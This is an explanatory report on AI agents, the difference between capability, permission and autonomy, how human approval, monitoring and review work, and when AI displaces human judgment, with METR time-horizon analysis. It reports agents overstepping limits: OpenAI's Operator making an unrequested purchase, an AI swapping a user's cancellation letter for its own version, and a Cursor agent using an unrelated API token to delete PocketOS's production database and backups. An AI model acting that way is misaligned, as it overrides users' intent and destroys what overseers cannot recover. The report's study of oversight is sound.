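# Which autonomous AI capabilities could displace human decision-making, and how oversight changes the risk

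## Background: AI agents, permissions and human oversight

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. Software development is the largest use of agents so far, with smaller uses in customer service, sales and finance. Agents can make decisions that people used to make, such as which fix to apply to a website, which customer gets a refund or which supplier gets an order. How much an agent decides depends partly on what it can do, and partly on what people allow it to do and how closely they monitor it.

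The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion back to the 1970s and shows that even the leading companies define the word differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has described them as systems in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use. Both definitions include independence, which makes it awkward to ask how independent a particular agent is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, defines agents by their tools instead, so it leaves that question open.

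### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. On its own, it can only produce more text. Suppose customers tell the owner of an online shop that the "Pay" button does nothing on a phone. The model can suggest what might be wrong and write a corrected line of code, but the owner still has to find the right file, paste the line in, check the result and upload the page.

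An agent also does those remaining steps. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for the company's programming agent, describes a model, a set of tools, and software called the harness that connects them. The harness gives the model the owner's request and a list of tools for reading files, changing files, running commands and searching the web. The model responds with text that names a tool and what to do with it. The harness carries out the instruction and adds the output to the text the model works from, and the model then produces the next instruction.

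In the shop example, the agent might open the files behind the checkout page and find that a cookie banner covers the button on narrow screens. It edits the style sheet and runs the shop's automated tests. One test fails because the banner now hides the price, so the agent edits the style sheet again. The tests then pass, and it runs the command that copies the new files to the public server. Anthropic describes this cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and a long job can chain dozens of ordinary actions in this way. The cycle is useful because the agent uses each result to choose its next action, so an error message that would have left a bare model stuck helps the agent continue.

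An agent's model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The window has to hold the conversation, the files and the output of commands. When it fills up, the harness replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can get lost. If the owner wrote "don't touch the prices" at the start of a long job, the summary may omit that instruction. Anthropic advises putting standing rules in a separate file, which the harness loads at the start of every session.

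### Capability, affordance, permission and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone allows it to. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, use the term for what a system can do with the best prompting and enough resources, which may be much more than it ordinarily does. If the shop owner switches to a newer model, it may find the banner where the older one only changed the colour of the button, even though the tools, the rules and the owner's attention are the same.

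An affordance is a resource or channel through which a system can affect the world, such as internet access or a bank account. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance without asking first. An agent can have either without the other. Stix and colleagues describe one agent that can open and read a social media site but has no permission to post, and another that is permitted to post but cannot reach the site.

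In the shop, the most important affordance is the password to the public server. Without it, the agent can repair only its own copy of the page, even if the model is very capable and the owner has given it full permission to publish. Once the agent has the password, its permissions can still vary. On Monday night the owner authorises changes only to a private test copy, and on Tuesday night to the live page as well. The model and the password are the same on both nights, and nobody watches either run.

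A limit stated only in a user's request does not prevent an agent from exceeding it. Stix and colleagues cite the case of Operator, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to seek consent before buying things, but Operator was still able to make purchases. Removing an affordance, such as the ability to make purchases, is a cruder but more dependable limit, and Stix and colleagues advise asking whether the task needs each affordance.

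Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They imagine an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but has only a calculator as a tool. This agent is highly autonomous, even though it can affect very little. Similarly, the shop owner can keep the model, the password and the permissions the same and either dictate each edit or type a one-sentence instruction and leave the agent to work overnight.

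Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system, so under their account an agent that takes step-by-step orders from a second agent would have little autonomy. If the concern is whether people still make the decisions, only supervision by people should count.

Companies have their own reasons to keep these properties apart. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), writing from inside the oil company ExxonMobil in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare an agent with an employee who could do a job alone but still needs approval. An agent's capability limits how much autonomy an organisation can grant it. The actual level, one of five in their scheme, depends on the risk, who answers for mistakes, and whether people can reverse what the agent does. A weaker system may get more autonomy than a stronger one if its task is narrow enough.

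Some usage data also suggest that autonomy does not depend on capability alone. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, but if capability alone determined autonomy, it should have jumped with each new model. Growing trust among heavy users and more ambitious tasks are more likely causes, though the study could not separate them. The median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, so the trend applies only to a small share of use, and the longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

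### Three basic forms of oversight

The most direct form of oversight is approval before each action. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent waits for the user's consent before every file edit and every command. The shop's owner therefore has a chance to refuse anything before it reaches customers. Reviewing each action takes the owner's time, and longer jobs take more of it. Anthropic examined traffic from its customers' own software and found that a person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones.

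A person can instead let the agent run, monitor it and interrupt if necessary. For example, the owner watches the commands scroll past, notices that the agent has opened the price list, and presses a key to cancel the running action. This works only if the owner is looking, understands what is on the screen and reacts before the command finishes, which takes only seconds when the agent is publishing a web page.

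As users gain experience with an agent, they seem to approve fewer actions individually and rely more on monitoring. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run without manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by the time a user has completed about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise over that period, from 5 percent of turns to around 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as active supervision, which seems partly right, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). The interruption rate therefore mostly measures how often users steer the agent, and is weak evidence of how often they catch a harmful action.

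The third form is review after the agent finishes, when the owner reads through the changes and tries the button on a phone. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can still undo the damage. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the owner can rewind the edits, but Anthropic notes that these checkpoints do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. Restoring the old page does not reverse orders that customers placed overnight at a wrong price. Zheng and colleagues make the same distinction between a coding agent that saves its changes to a version-controlled archive, where people can reverse them, and an agent that sends control commands to a chemical process.

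Researchers also describe a person as in the loop, on the loop or off the loop. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) lists this scale among the ways of grading autonomous systems. In the loop corresponds roughly to approval, and on the loop to monitoring. Off the loop means that nobody supervises the run, so the only possible check is a review afterwards.

Most real arrangements mix these forms. The shop owner might allow all edits but insist on approving publication, so that review is concentrated where a mistake would be hardest to undo. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) similarly argues that an agent's level of autonomy should help determine what kind of human oversight is needed, and where and when. A program that only executes a predefined workflow may need very little oversight.

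Software now does some of the reviewing that people used to do. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code's default was for users to approve each action manually. According to the current documentation, interactive terminal sessions start in a mode where a classifier, a program that sorts actions by risk, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Users can still watch and interrupt if they choose to.

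In overall figures from early 2026, about 73 percent of tool uses appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Only 0.8 percent looked irreversible, which is about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. Claude itself made these classifications, looking at single actions out of context. Anthropic listed releasing fixes to live web applications, the shop owner's task, among the riskier kinds of use, with a risk score of 3.6 out of 10.

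### What "catastrophic" means

Much of the debate about autonomous AI concerns large-scale harm, which writers often call catastrophic without saying how large they mean. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold. It reports a survey of 272 specialists that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. On the study's five-step severity scale, catastrophic harm means, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

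Some of these conditions are harder to meet than others. Taken literally, the first two would equate a death with $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the steps of the scale may not match across kinds of harm; lasting authoritarian rule, for example, might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. An estimate of the chance that a risk will be "catastrophic" therefore covers a wide range of events, including a purely financial disaster that kills nobody.

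The harm an agent could cause depends as much on where it is used as on how well it performs. Stix and colleagues call this the deployment context, and contrast a system that transcribes archive documents for a military with one in active use for targeting. The same model could do either job with the same error rate.

### Agents in late 2026

Agents are now very good at work whose results a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest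 model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Agents do less well on work that calls for judgment. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). At the research organisation Epoch AI, Hong tried six models on the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

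To repair a checkout page, an AI agent must be able to read, change and publish code. To take over decisions in a company or government, it might also need other abilities, such as persuading the people in charge or coordinating many agents. Which of these abilities, alone or combined, are enough for a system to make decisions that people used to make? How does the risk change when people approve, watch or review less of what the system does?

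## When has a system replaced human judgment?

An AI system has displaced human judgment when effective control over a class of decisions has passed from people to the system, regardless of who officially has the right to decide. This can happen for one class of decisions and not another. For example, an agent that repairs a shop's checkout page may choose every line of the style sheet while the owner still sets the prices. Displacement is not always bad, since few drivers want to go back to setting a car's ignition timing by hand.

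### The four stages of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A machine can take over each stage to a different degree. Whoever controls the information can settle the choice in advance, even when someone else selects the decision.

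*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives an example from criminal law. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. The prosecutor made the decision, but the officer's incomplete file explains the mistake. Another careful prosecutor with the same file would probably have done the same.

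A person can also carry out a decision that a system has made. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), an AI system replaced a cancellation letter with one that only suspended the arrangement. Of 60 participants, 52 sent a letter; 45 sent the AI's version and 7 sent a cancellation. About the same share sent a letter when the AI complied, so counting sent letters would not have revealed the change. The researchers recorded participants' final intentions after the letters were sent, so some people may have understood the change and accepted it.

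### Formal and real authority

Economists studied the same problem in companies long before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A company's top executives may have the right to reject any project a division proposes, yet approve nearly all of them because the division knows far more about the projects.

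In their model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and proposes one. The superior can investigate too, but this takes effort. A superior who knows what the projects are worth picks the best one, overruling the subordinate if necessary. A superior who does not know does best to accept the proposal, because a blind choice could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior could refuse.

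The model also predicts that the superior will put less effort into checking when the subordinate's preferences are closer to the superior's own. In a simple version, one project is worth B to the superior and the other is worth nothing. Let α be the probability that the subordinate prefers the project worth B. If the subordinate always has a proposal ready, the superior gains (1 − α)B on average by becoming informed. That gain is half of B when α is 0.5 but only a twentieth of B when α is 0.95, and checking may then no longer be worth the effort. An AI system could therefore gain real authority because its proposals improve, with no change in who has the right to decide.

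### A test for displacement

This distinction suggests a test. Suppose the person left, or disagreed with the system. How often would the outcome differ?

The share of outcomes that would change if a manager left can differ from the share the manager would disagree with after examining every proposal properly. For example, a bank manager and an insurance manager might each approve 98 percent of an AI system's proposals. The bank manager examines 10 percent of proposals, but would reject 20 percent of all proposals if they were all examined properly. The insurance manager examines 80 percent, and would reject only 2.5 percent of all proposals. If either manager left, 2 percent of outcomes would change, because each overrules the system that often. Yet the bank manager approves proposals they would have rejected in 18 percent of cases, compared with 0.5 percent for the insurance manager.

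The insurance manager mostly agrees with the system after independent thought, and a test that only removes the person cannot distinguish this from deference. A more informative measure is how many proposals the person stops, out of those they would reject after a proper look. The bank manager stops 10 percent of these and the insurance manager 80 percent. By this measure, the system has displaced most of the bank manager's judgment and little of the insurance manager's. Displacement is a matter of degree because the measure has no natural cut-off.

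In practice, nobody knows in advance which proposals a manager would reject. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people record their own judgment before they see the system's recommendation, and that organisations audit a sample of the cases where the two agree. Either step would help to tell the two managers apart. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that subordinates may never propose what they expect the superior to refuse. A system that has learned from past refusals might similarly avoid proposals that the reviewer would refuse. The low number of refusals would then be a result of the reviewer's influence, and the system's proposals might change if the reviewer left for good.

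One can also reverse the comparison by removing the AI. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) counts an AI system as the cause of a decision if the person would have decided differently without it, as when a clinician finds a cancer only because image-reading software pointed it out. *Offloading Score* (2026) measures reliance with a similar comparison, by estimating how users would have done each step of their work alone. The researchers asked 20 users to rate such estimates for five of their own steps, and the users found most of the estimates plausible. These methods measure the AI's influence rather than displacement, since the clinician may owe many correct diagnoses to the software and still reject its bad suggestions.

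The test also fails when the system has changed what the person wants, because the person will then have nothing to object to.

### Five levels of agent autonomy

Feng and colleagues grade agents by the role the user plays. Their running example is a request for a report on generative AI use in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do | What the agent does in the example |
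|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan and direct all the work | Suggests search terms and summarises pages on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the planning and the work, and take over at any time | Reads and summarises reports while the user analyses data |
| 3 | Consultant | Give feedback and preferences, often without a way to take over directly | Plans and does the research, and asks which topics to explore further |
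| 4 | Approver | Supply passwords, clear obstacles and sign off important actions | Chooses the data and the format, then asks for confirmation |
| 5 | Observer | Read the activity log and switch the agent off | Produces the whole report alone |

The example supports their claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, because the model and its tools are the same in every row. The usage data in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also support it. Anthropic concluded from these data that existing models could work with more autonomy than they currently do.

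Developers can require a strong agent to ask for approval, but they can't freely choose how much autonomy to give a weak one, because it isn't useful without supervision. In the scheme of Zheng and colleagues, for example, a system that can only reason and advise can go no higher than the second level of permitted autonomy.

Feng and colleagues' proposed measure of autonomy also depends partly on capability, because it reflects how much help an agent needs. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the agent's level. An agent built to work alone would not qualify for level 5 if it usually failed without help.

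A more serious difficulty is that the developer chooses which controls the user has, while the user decides whether to use them. On Aghion and Tirole's account, people will check a good agent less than a poor one, so a more capable agent may gain real authority while its official level stays the same. Feng and colleagues recognize part of this problem when they ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4 and point out that an agent needing only a simple approval may be about as risky as one needing none. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts their levels, adds that whether people can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approved it.

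So the claim holds for the product's design, but the level does not settle who really decides, even when it is low. Zheng and colleagues place systems that only give advice near the bottom of their scale, although they acknowledge that bad advice can degrade human decisions. The police officer in Davidovic's example only gave information, but that was enough to determine the decision.

### Meaningful human control

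The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep control over lethal force, but they did not agree on what this required. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is present but hardly in control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

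Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would want to call off an attack because children were standing near the target, the system would have to detect the children and hold fire. Good results so far do not prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that correctly distinguished wolves from huskies, but only by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

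Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Although they all mean well, none of them meets the condition, because each has only one of the two kinds of understanding.

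Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. The relevant reasons may belong to designers or legislators, so a driverless car that reliably obeys traffic law could be under meaningful human control with nobody at the wheel. City planners could help by giving such cars separate lanes, which would keep them out of situations they cannot handle. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that a system fails tracking if it runs autonomously and allows intervention only in extreme cases. This seems too strict, because an airbag allows no intervention when it fires, yet it serves its designers' reasons well.

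The airbag also shows that a system can displace human judgment without people losing control. The driver has no say in when it inflates, but people are still in control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense. Meeting their conditions for meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. They accept that a weapon can be under such control while it carries out a commander's deliberate and unlawful attack.

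### Four hard cases

An aircraft's autopilot controls small movements of the wing and tail surfaces, while the pilot chooses the destination. The division is less clear with the collision-avoidance systems Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, which make an aircraft swerve away from another one. Pilots defer to these systems by default in split-second emergencies, but may override them, for instance when the other pilot is obviously ignoring the equivalent system. The system has largely replaced the pilot's judgment about the swerve, for good reasons. Humans can still have meaningful control, because responsibility can be traced to the pilot, who should have checked the system before relying on it, or to the engineers and inspectors whose work the pilot had to trust.

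Cars that alternate between human and automated driving are more troubling. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio examine them through the tracking condition in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*. Their design assumes that drivers are able and motivated to do their part when needed, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers should test this assumption with psychological research.

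Suppose 200 people apply for a job, and software selects five for a recruiter, who interviews them all and hires one. The recruiter decides which of the five gets the job, but the software made 195 of the 199 rejections, and the recruiter cannot disagree with those without seeing the applications. A recruiter who regularly read a sample of the rejected applications, and sometimes put someone back on the list, would regain some authority.

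*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) lists recruiters, judges, physicians and caseworkers among the people whose decisions AI can shape while they remain formally in charge. It argues that the person affected by a decision also needs room to understand and question it. Even a recruiter who reads all 200 applications carefully could still give rejected applicants no way to object.

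Davidovic considers agents that combine drone footage, intercepted messages and written reports to identify possible targets. Such an agent would choose which sensors to use, which conflicting reports to believe and when to consult a person. An officer might make the final decision, but in seconds and only from material the agent had selected. Davidovic concludes that this is not human judgment "in any substantive sense". Davidovic also argues that no person could keep up with the agent well enough to monitor it, so another AI tool would have to do so and would add its own interpretations.

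This conclusion is persuasive for an officer who has only seconds to decide. Aghion and Tirole find that superiors investigate less when a decision is urgent, and sometimes do best to accept a proposal without investigating at all. But the conclusion goes too far as a general claim about agents that process intelligence. Human analysts have always selected what commanders see, and an officer with an hour, the original footage and an independent source could still find a serious mistake. The case is also partly a forecast. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management platform from the defence company Anduril, relies on agents built on language models, although a US defence strategy from January 2026 calls for using agents both to plan campaigns and to execute strikes.

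**A minister who follows expert advice.** A health minister accepts every recommendation from a panel of scientists about the interval between two vaccine doses. If the minister left and the recommendations took effect automatically, the interval would be the same. The panel has real authority over the interval, which may be sensible because the minister would probably choose worse alone. But the minister may still have appointed the panel, set its aims and kept the option of asking a rival one. Aghion and Tirole also distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, in which an informed superior leaves minor matters to subordinates but intervenes in important ones, so a forbearing minister still controls the important decisions.

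The same reasoning applies if an AI system replaces the panel, but the minister could find it harder to get an independent second opinion. If the rival panel consulted the same model, its agreement would be much weaker evidence that the advice was right.

### Three routes to displacement

Someone with the right to decide can deliberately delegate real authority to a system. At the highest level in Zheng and colleagues' scheme, which they nickname "mind off", people set policies in advance and the agent then makes and carries out decisions without intervention. Many organisations could each have good reasons to delegate this way, even if the combined effect on society were something none of them wanted.

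Delegation can be hard to reverse in practice even when the arrangement allows it. Aghion and Tirole analyse cases where a subordinate may start a project without approval and the superior may stop it later at some loss. A superior who discovers a mistake will intervene only if the mistake would do more harm than the intervention. If undoing a published change costs the shop's owner an hour of sales, the owner will tolerate any error that costs less, so the agent keeps real authority over changes whose errors stay below that amount.

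Habitual deference develops without any such decision, when people keep their formal authority but gradually stop examining what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests and suggests that review can become habitual, though the bank and insurance managers show why an approval rate alone cannot prove it. Heavier workloads also encourage deference, since a person supervising ten agents has less attention for each than a person supervising two.

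Organisational rules can also make deference easier. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) discusses an AI system that recommends how to allocate work, and observes that the system's influence can grow without any change in its technical capabilities. If a company starts to require a written reason from managers who depart from the recommendation, but none from those who follow it, busy managers will probably depart from it less often.

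The remaining route is unsanctioned action, in which a system acts without authorisation from anyone entitled to give it. A single case, such as the unrequested purchase by OpenAI's Operator, is not displacement, because the user could still decide about the next purchase. It would become displacement if the agent kept making such purchases and people could not notice or stop them.

These routes can also combine. In the letter experiment, the AI substituted its own text without permission, but the text had no effect until a participant sent it. A system may therefore not need its own access to a mailbox or bank account if someone with that access passes on its work without checking it.

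## Writing, releasing and running software over long tasks

Discussions of autonomous AI often start with software because code lets an agent act on most other systems. Banks, shops and hospitals run on programs that accept instructions from other programs. An agent that can write code can send those instructions itself, without a button or form that someone designed for it. It can also build tools it lacks. If the shop owner's agent has no tool for comparing a thousand orders with a thousand payments, it can write a short program to do it.

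A program can also keep running after people stop watching it. If the agent schedules a job that adjusts the shop's prices every night, the job will still be changing prices a month later, even if the owner looked at it only once.

### Writing, releasing and operating

Newly written code doesn't affect customers until someone releases it by putting it on a live system. Operating the software after that includes watching for errors, restarting what has stopped and restoring lost data. In the shop, an agent can release a fix with the server password, but to operate the site it also needs continuing access to orders and customer records.

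Organisations can hand one of these jobs to AI and keep the others. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, AI generates 75 percent of Google's new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and human developers then review it. The developers keep the formal authority to accept the code, but how much real authority they have depends on how carefully they review it.

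*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports measurements from inside OpenAI. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Running software is therefore not always harder for agents than writing it, although checking a training run is easier than deciding whether to stop an expensive one.

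### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how large a software job an agent can complete. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as fast as they can. For most tasks, METR then sets the task's length to the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that one very slow attempt cannot distort much.

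An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to predict the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The chance is high for tasks that take a few minutes and falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task and does not measure how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. Each task must also be a single coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks.

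*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 METR put the best public models at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR was running out of hard tasks by then. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or longer, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added much longer tasks. The newest figures, which Faisal reported, are a horizon of about a working week and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

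The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats its figures for how long tasks take humans as precise, although some are based on very few attempts and others on estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

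A doubling of the time horizon also represents different amounts of progress depending on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

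### Why success half the time is not enough

To replace a person, an agent usually has to succeed at far more than half of its tasks, since few employers would keep a programmer who failed half the time and left someone else to find the failures. At that higher success rate, the agent can handle only much shorter tasks.

A simple model shows how sharply the length of task an agent can finish falls as the required reliability rises. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work, measured by how long a human would take. If it has a 50 percent chance of finishing a 16-hour task, its chance of finishing a t-hour task is 0.5^(t/16). It would have an 80 percent chance of finishing a task of about five hours, and a 99 percent chance of finishing one of about 14 minutes (t = 16 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.23 hours). If the 50 percent horizon is 40 hours, roughly the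 current figure, the 99 percent horizon is about 35 minutes.

METR's measurements suggest that time horizons fall more steeply, as the required success rate rises, than a constant failure rate would imply. The models with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent success had a horizon of only about 1.5 hours at 80 percent, rather than nearly four. On METR's fitted curve, the odds of success rise by a fixed factor each time the task halves in length. Three halvings, from 12 hours to 1.5, raise the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. Odds of 99:1 would take about seven more, which leaves a task of about 44 seconds. A constant failure rate would give ten minutes. METR publishes no 99 percent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

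Both calculations assume that failure depends mostly on task length. METR's page describes a different pattern for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A business that knew which tasks the agent always completes could rely on it for those, even if its average success rate was poor. Repeated attempts would help with the mixed group if someone could recognise a successful one, but not with the tasks the agent always fails.

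The assumption of a constant failure rate also fails when an agent checks its own work, because it can repair mistakes before they ruin the job. If an extra set of tests let the agent find and fix nine in ten such mistakes, the 14 minutes would become about 2 hours and 20 minutes. The measured horizon already reflects the checking that agents do during METR's tests, so only additional checks would lengthen it. Those checks would also miss many misunderstandings. For example, an agent that wrongly believes the shop owner wants the cookie banner removed will write a test to confirm that the banner is gone.

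METR's human times leave out people's failed attempts. ErnestScribbler found that counting those attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. How much reliability a job needs depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A website owner who can restore yesterday's page in a minute might accept 80 percent reliability, but a hospital could not accept that for software that controls drug doses.

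If the trend holds, the gap may close fairly soon. Under the constant failure rate, completing a full day's work with 99 percent reliability requires a 50 percent horizon of about 550 hours. That is almost four doublings above 40 hours, or about 14 months at the current pace. Under METR's steeper decline, it would take a little over two years. Both estimates also assume that METR's tasks resemble ordinary work.

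### Labour and judgment

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, which isn't true of many jobs. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, since an employee who knows the project would need less time. It also found that agents do substantially worse when people assess the whole result than when a program checks part of it. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs first counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

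Data from inside AI companies suggest that agents have much shorter time horizons on real requests than METR's results imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's results, which gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. Naam puts this at 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 177 times the horizon in Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of agents, because some real requests are vague or impossible and a person would fail them too, whereas METR selects tasks that people can complete. Still, the direction of the gap fits METR's own warnings.

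The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to ordinary paid work. It tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 reported 41.3 percent for that model, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

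This is a very large rise in a year, and some of the improvement is in judgment, since a freelancer has to interpret a brief and decide when the work is good enough. But the client has already decided that the project is worth doing and what it should achieve, so an agent could score 100 percent and still be unable to choose which projects a company should commission. At 41.3 percent, most of the agent's results fall short, so the client also has to check which ones are good enough.

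In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). These figures come from the company's own programmers.

The 88 percent covers very different kinds of involvement. A programmer who chooses the whole design in one sentence and leaves the agent to write a thousand lines has kept the important decision, while one who only corrects the spelling of a label has decided very little. Company rules and habits may also account for some of the involvement, so the figure is weak evidence of what the agents could do alone. It does show that the share of code an AI writes is a poor measure of how much it decides.

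Training methods help explain why judgment lags. Companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed. It works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but according to Newsroom America, it is harder to apply to choices such as a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model did well on hard software tasks but made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. Later, in METR's November tests, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

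### The PocketOS deletion

An agent with ordinary skill can do great damage if it has too much access. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. The founder, Jeremy Crane, described the deletion in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and in an interview with Aquino (2026) for *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*.

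The agent came from the programming tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that two sets of credentials did not match. It chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so, it searched for an API token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

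The token was meant for managing web domains, but Railway's system accepted it for any operation, including deletion, and did not ask for confirmation. The volume had the same name in the test and live environments, and it also held the backups. The volume and its backups were gone in nine seconds. Crane was watching but did not understand what had happened until customers began to text that their systems were down.

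The agent showed poor judgment by guessing when it could have asked. But if the token had worked only for domains, the same guess would have produced an error message. A request for confirmation might have given Crane time to notice the mistake, and a backup stored elsewhere would have made recovery much easier. Greater programming skill would not have reduced the loss once the agent had sent the command. A weaker agent might have done less harm, because it might not have found the token.

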